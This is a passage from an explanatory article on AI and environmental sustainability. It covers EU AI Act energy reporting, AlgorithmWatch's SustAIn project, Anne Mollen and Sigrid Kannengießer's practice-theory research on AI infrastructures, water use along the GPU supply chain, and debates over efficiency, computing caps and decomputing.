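Alder and colleagues point out that the Act also does not cover water consumption and exempts most open-source general-purpose models from the energy rule. They argue that regulators could still cover inference indirectly, because providers must tell their business customers what technical means are needed to run a model, and customers could estimate energy use from that. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this reading.

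An amending law of 8 July 2026 introduced the postponement, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the detailed documentation requirements remain undefined until the standards arrive. The Commission also asked companies how to measure AI's energy use and emissions, in a consultation open for expressions of interest until 10 May 2026, according to Nemko Digital's *EU targets AI energy consumption transparency*. The consultation has since closed, and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission's AI Office will publish a summary.

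Mollen and Vieth-Ditlmann wrote in 2023 that the technical means existed but the political will did not. The slow work on standards suggests they were somewhat too optimistic about the technical means. A company could measure its own training run, but there was no agreed method for comparing companies' figures, especially for inference, where they themselves said reliable metrics were missing. Their argument about political will is stronger, because public access to the figures requires no new technology. Google and the French company Mistral have published figures per request, as Ebert and colleagues note, but nobody can work out the models' total consumption without the total number of requests.

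Vieth-Ditlmann continued to press the point in March 2024, when he submitted the German version of *Just Measure It* to a hearing of the German parliament's advisory council on sustainable development, as part of the handout *Nachhaltige KI* (2024). AlgorithmWatch now lists him as manager of the completed project. Mollen has belonged to a group working on sustainable AI within the German Committee for Sustainability Research, according to the author note in The Portobello Bookshop's *AI Infrastructures and Sustainability*.

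The project's results are still used to some extent. The Bundesnetzagentur refers companies to SustAIn's checklists, and *Impact Matters!* (2026), a paper proposing a way to audit AI projects, cites the later journal version of the criteria paper.

The public has also had difficulty getting information about data centres. Those with a capacity of at least 500 kW must report to an EU database under a separate energy law, but the database publishes only aggregate numbers. A provision keeps individual centres' energy and water use secret. Research by AlgorithmWatch and Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, found that the Commission had copied the provision's text from an amendment suggested by Microsoft and the lobby group Digital Europe.

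## Research in Münster on the infrastructures behind AI

A company that fills in SustAIn's questionnaire can answer questions about its own software, but can hardly do so for the mines, chip factories and power grids that the software depends on. Mollen's research in Münster focuses on these infrastructures. She works mostly with Sigrid Kannengießer, a professor of communication specialising in media sociology.

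Mollen is a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Münster. The university's research portal lists two current affiliations for her, Kannengießer's professorship and the Center of Interdisciplinary Sustainability Research. Her publisher's author note from 2026 describes her subject as social and environmental justice in automation and digital media. Her staff page lists her as an adviser to AlgorithmWatch, but it is out of date, since it also still lists her as leading SustAIn. Neither the portal nor the author note mentions AlgorithmWatch, so she may still advise it, but these sources don't confirm it.

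The Münster research on AI and sustainability began in 2022. According to the University of Münster, its guiding questions are what effects generative AI has and how developers, research networks, politicians and users try to make it more sustainable. The university lists the funding as "equity resources", which probably means its own money and not a research grant. Mollen and Kannengießer worked out their approach at conferences, starting with talks in Bremen and Bonn in May 2023. A talk in Berlin in June 2024 preceded a book chapter, and a talk in Denver in June 2025 preceded a journal article with almost the same title.

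### From devices to practices

At the start of their chapter *Shaping AI (more) sustainably*, Mollen and Kannengießer (2025) write that most research on sustainable AI comes from machine learning and deals mainly with the carbon emissions from training large language models, the models behind chatbots. Some studies add water use or hardware, or suggest remedies such as smaller datasets and better times and places for training. Mollen and Kannengießer find this work helpful, but say it explains little about how AI becomes unsustainable because it leaves out who does what.

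They quote the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe's definition of sustainable AI as an example of this technical view. This is a little unfair to her because, as Schütze (2024) points out in *The Problem of Sustainable AI*, she also requires that AI not be socially or economically unsustainable. SustAIn's criteria also covered social and economic sustainability. The criticism applies better to the studies that measure models, many of which cover only energy, water and emissions.

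Mollen and Kannengießer's alternative is practice theory, an approach in sociology that studies what people routinely do and the things they do it with. They use Andreas Reckwitz's definition of a practice as "a routinised type of behaviour" whose connected elements are bodily and mental activities, things and their use, background knowledge, know-how, emotions and motives. For an engineer who trains language models, the practice includes typing commands, a cluster of chips, knowing how to divide the work among them, a shared belief that larger models do better, and the ambition to top a ranking. If the employer starts charging each team for its electricity, or colleagues begin to admire small models, the engineer may use the same chips quite differently. Mollen and Kannengießer therefore assume that people can change AI infrastructures by changing their practices.

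They include people in the infrastructure for the same reason. Following the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, they treat infrastructure as a relation that depends on what people do, rather than, as is usual, as a thing on which something else runs. Somebody asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't see the data centre, but a farmer next door to it may have to compete with it for water. Mollen's dissertation had dealt with the people who produced comment sections and those who used them. This work includes many more kinds of people, some of whom may never use AI.

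In February 2026 the two applied this approach to ethics in the journal *Human-Machine Communication*. In *The material condition*, Mollen and Kannengießer (2026) call for an "infrastructural turn". They want researchers to examine how people design, build and maintain generative AI, and in what social conditions. They argue that ethical concerns take shape there as well as in conversations, where a chatbot might, for example, mislead its user or give away private data. They describe infrastructures as contested spaces in global production chains. They also call the ethical concerns contingent, meaning that they depend on how people have organised production and that people could organise it differently.

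They are right that a chatbot can treat its user well and still harm somebody else. But a "contingent" harm, one that people could avoid, may still continue because those who could stop it have no reason to. An engineer can often choose a smaller model, but a factory worker can't choose which chemicals to work with. Both take part in the practices that produce AI, so a description of those practices must also cover who has power over whom. Mollen puts this question first in her sole-authored essay of December 2024, *Wer schreibt die KI-Zukunft?* ("Who is writing the AI future?"), where she asks who decides how companies develop AI, who profits, and who loses out along the value chain.

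### Water from the mine to the data centre

Water is a good example of an ethical concern that changes along the chain. The facts here come from Valdivia (2026), in *Follow the Thing*, a chapter in the book that Mollen co-edited. Ana Valdivia, a researcher at Oxford, follows the graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that companies use to train most large AI models. She takes her method from the geographer Ian Cook, who in 2004 traced a papaya from a London supermarket back to a farm in Jamaica. Her chapter is about much more than water, but water comes up at each of these stages:

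- Mining: a GPU contains silicon, copper, tin, gold, tantalum and other materials. Processing minerals takes large quantities of water and can contaminate sources nearby.
- Chip manufacturing: TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the chips, reported using 260,000 cubic metres of water a day. During a severe drought in 2021, Taiwan's government put chip factories ahead of agriculture, which angered farmers.
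- Data centres: Meta used 22 million litres to train its model Llama 3. Valdivia compares this with what one Londoner would use in just over 400 years.

The Meta figure equals 22,000 cubic metres, and TSMC used almost twelve times as much every day. Only part of TSMC's water use is for AI, because it also makes chips for phones, cars and much else. Still, a company that reported exactly how much cooling water its training runs used would leave out a large user of water further up the supply chain.

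The ethical question changes as well, and a single figure in litres can't represent all of these differences. At the data centre, the question is mostly how much water the operator uses and whether the area can spare it. In Taiwan, the government decided who would get too little water, and the farmers had no contract with any AI company and no product to boycott. Near a mine, residents may care less about how much water is used than about whether they can still drink what remains.

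It is much harder to say how much of the harm AI adds. Valdivia cites a study by Roussilhe and colleagues, who found that water use at 16 Taiwanese electronics manufacturers rose by 6.1% a year between 2015 and 2020, or about a third in total. The figures support Valdivia's point that efficiency alone has not stopped the electronics industry's footprint from growing. But they predate the boom in generative AI, so they provide little evidence about chatbots.

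### The 2026 book

*AI Infrastructures and Sustainability* came out in March 2026. Mollen edited it with Kannengießer, Fieke Jansen of the University of Amsterdam and Julia Velkova of Linköping University. The book is part of a series from ECREA, the European association whose young scholars' network Mollen once chaired. Topics in its 16 chapters include mining in Amazonia, power grids in Sweden, Microsoft's cloud business and the sustainability reports of the Russian company Yandex.

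In the introduction to *De-Centring Artificial Intelligence and Rethinking Sustainability*, Mollen, Jansen and colleagues (2026) propose studying AI along its infrastructures, by which they mean the "manifold relations that actors have with AI", from the mining of minerals to the finished commodity. The subject therefore includes copper mines as well as agreements between newspapers and AI companies.

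The editors want to widen media and communication research on AI and automation to include what the technology physically consists of, and to follow AI along its whole infrastructure rather than look only at the product. They think this will help explain the inequalities, economies and conflicts that come with AI.

Media scholars have something to add to research on AI infrastructures, even if hydrologists and economists may be better placed to study mines and power grids. Companies and governments have to persuade people that a data centre is necessary or green, and several chapters examine how they do this. However, if AI infrastructures include everything from a mine to a newspaper contract, as they do in this book, it becomes difficult to say what they exclude, and two researchers may use the term for quite different things.

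Studying infrastructures differs from rating single systems. SustAIn's self-assessment covers one system, for which one organisation is responsible. A chip factory or a power grid serves thousands of systems, and none of those systems' operators can decide who should get water in a drought. A system's rating can also improve while its total environmental impact grows. If a company halves the electricity its system needs per request, and users then send three times as many requests, the system consumes 50% more electricity.

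But a rating has one clear advantage, because it gives the operator a list of things to do. A study of infrastructures may conclude that a government, three companies and several thousand engineers all have to change their practices, without making any of them responsible for starting.

Mollen still tests single systems. In the 2024 essay she describes "transnational algorithmic fairness", a concept she developed with Cem Kozcuer and Felix Biessmann. They examined software that analyses images after earthquakes, hurricanes and other disasters to help coordinate rescue work, and asked whether it works equally well in different countries. They asked this because systems from the global North often perform worse elsewhere, and countries that don't build AI themselves have to use what others build.

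### Improve AI, limit it or drop the goal

Researchers who agree that AI damages the environment disagree about what to do about it. Some would measure the damage and improve AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe argue that AI is itself unsustainable but can help to predict environmental effects and use resources better. If both are true, it makes sense to keep the useful applications and reduce the damage. Engineers can start now, without waiting for the economic system to change, and outsiders can check the results if companies publish them. In *Considering the social and economic sustainability of AI*, Waelen and van Wynsberghe (2025) respond to the charge that this approach counts only carbon by turning to the other two parts of sustainability.

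The main objection is that efficiency may not reduce total consumption. In *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, Rehak (2024) expects most of the savings to be lost to rebound effects, in which people use more of something once it becomes cheaper. He points out that Google and Microsoft announced they would miss their climate targets because of AI. Google's emissions rose 48% over five years, according to one of the news reports he cites.

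Valdivia adds a commercial reason for doubt. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had developed a model for about $6 million, compared with $61.6 million for Llama 3, and the chip designer Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value in a day. Investors seem to have expected cheaper AI to reduce demand for chips, whereas a rebound effect would increase it. Valdivia concludes that firms that sell hardware have an interest in AI continuing to need a lot of it.

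Jansen's scarcity approach would limit computing itself. *More Compute for a Burning Planet* (2026), a chapter in the book, argues that the real problem is securing a sustainable future, not developing more AI. Governance should therefore start from planetary boundaries, and the state, as the key holder of power, should use its economic and technological means in the public interest. A limit is attractive because it does not depend on how users respond to efficiency. If a country capped the electricity for its data centres, a more efficient model would leave room for other uses under the cap, but the total would stay the same.

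Under a cap, somebody would have to decide whether a hospital's image analysis goes before a film studio's special effects, and companies could move their computing to a country without one. Relying on the state to enforce the cap is also awkward. The European Commission wants to triple the number of data centres in the EU, according to the book launch announcement by SPUI25, an Amsterdam venue for academic events. The chapter acknowledges this problem by presenting the scarcity approach as opposed to Europe's present entanglement of states and markets. But the proposal then can't begin until government policy changes, whereas engineers can compress a model without waiting for that.

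Other critics reject "sustainable AI" as a goal. Schütze distinguishes between AI as a technology, AI as the network of labour, data and materials behind it, and AI as an ideology. Within this ideology, Schütze argues, people take a future full of AI for granted and discuss only how to make it ethical and efficient. They don't discuss a world with much less AI, and critics who ask for greener models contribute to this omission. The AI Now Institute similarly complains in *Predatory Delay and Other Myths of Sustainable AI* (2024) that talk of AI for sustainability ignores present harms and exaggerates future benefits.

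Rehak uses city traffic to show that the technical discussion misses political decisions. Before a city can optimise its traffic with AI, it has to decide whether to optimise for cars, bicycles, low emissions or short journeys, and that political decision is the hardest part. He also warns against collecting ever more environmental data when people already know enough to act. He accepts that AI is useful for sorting waste and predicting when machines need maintenance, but he wants small systems for specific tasks, or ordinary statistics where those are enough.

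Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths, University of London, goes further in *AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing* (2025). He sees the pursuit of scale as the root problem and connects it to the belief in economic growth. He proposes "decomputing", which combines degrowth with undoing automation and involves people adopting "convivial" technologies together. "Convivial" is the social critic Ivan Illich's term for tools that people can control themselves.

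Part of McQuillan's case is that AI doesn't do what is claimed for it. This was easier to argue when he finished the chapter in spring 2025 than it is at the end of 2026. But his argument about growth doesn't depend on this point, because a system that works well attracts more users and so requires more computing.

The critics are most convincing about how the debate is framed. Their view that the goal mainly serves companies is less convincing, since AlgorithmWatch used the goal to demand resource data and Microsoft lobbied to keep data centres' figures secret.

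In her own texts, Mollen shares much of the critics' diagnosis. In the essay she writes that generative AI is not sustainable and that the belief in simple technical solutions to complex social problems is usually misguided. She is unconvinced by Microsoft's Brad Smith, who argues that AI's benefits will outweigh its environmental harms, and by OpenAI's Sam Altman, who expects AI to fix the climate. But she accepts that AI can save resources and improve predictions, and she and Kannengießer still look for ways to shape it "(more) sustainably". The essay proposes neither a cap on computing nor decomputing.

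It calls instead for other visions of the future. Mollen wants cultural policy to give artists room to make the effects of AI tangible and to imagine uses that are not about efficiency. She was writing for a brochure on cultural policy, which explains the emphasis. But the remedy is small compared with the problem she describes, because an exhibition may change what people want from AI, but other people still have to decide on the next data centre.

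Mollen and Jansen presented the book at its launch in Amsterdam on 2 September 2026. SPUI25's announcement is blunter than the essay. It calls the EU's reliance on efficiency, or "sustainability through optimization", flawed, and asks why Europe is deepening conflicts around the world "to build places where machines thrive". The announcement names no author, so it is not evidence that Mollen has come to accept Jansen's limits on computing.
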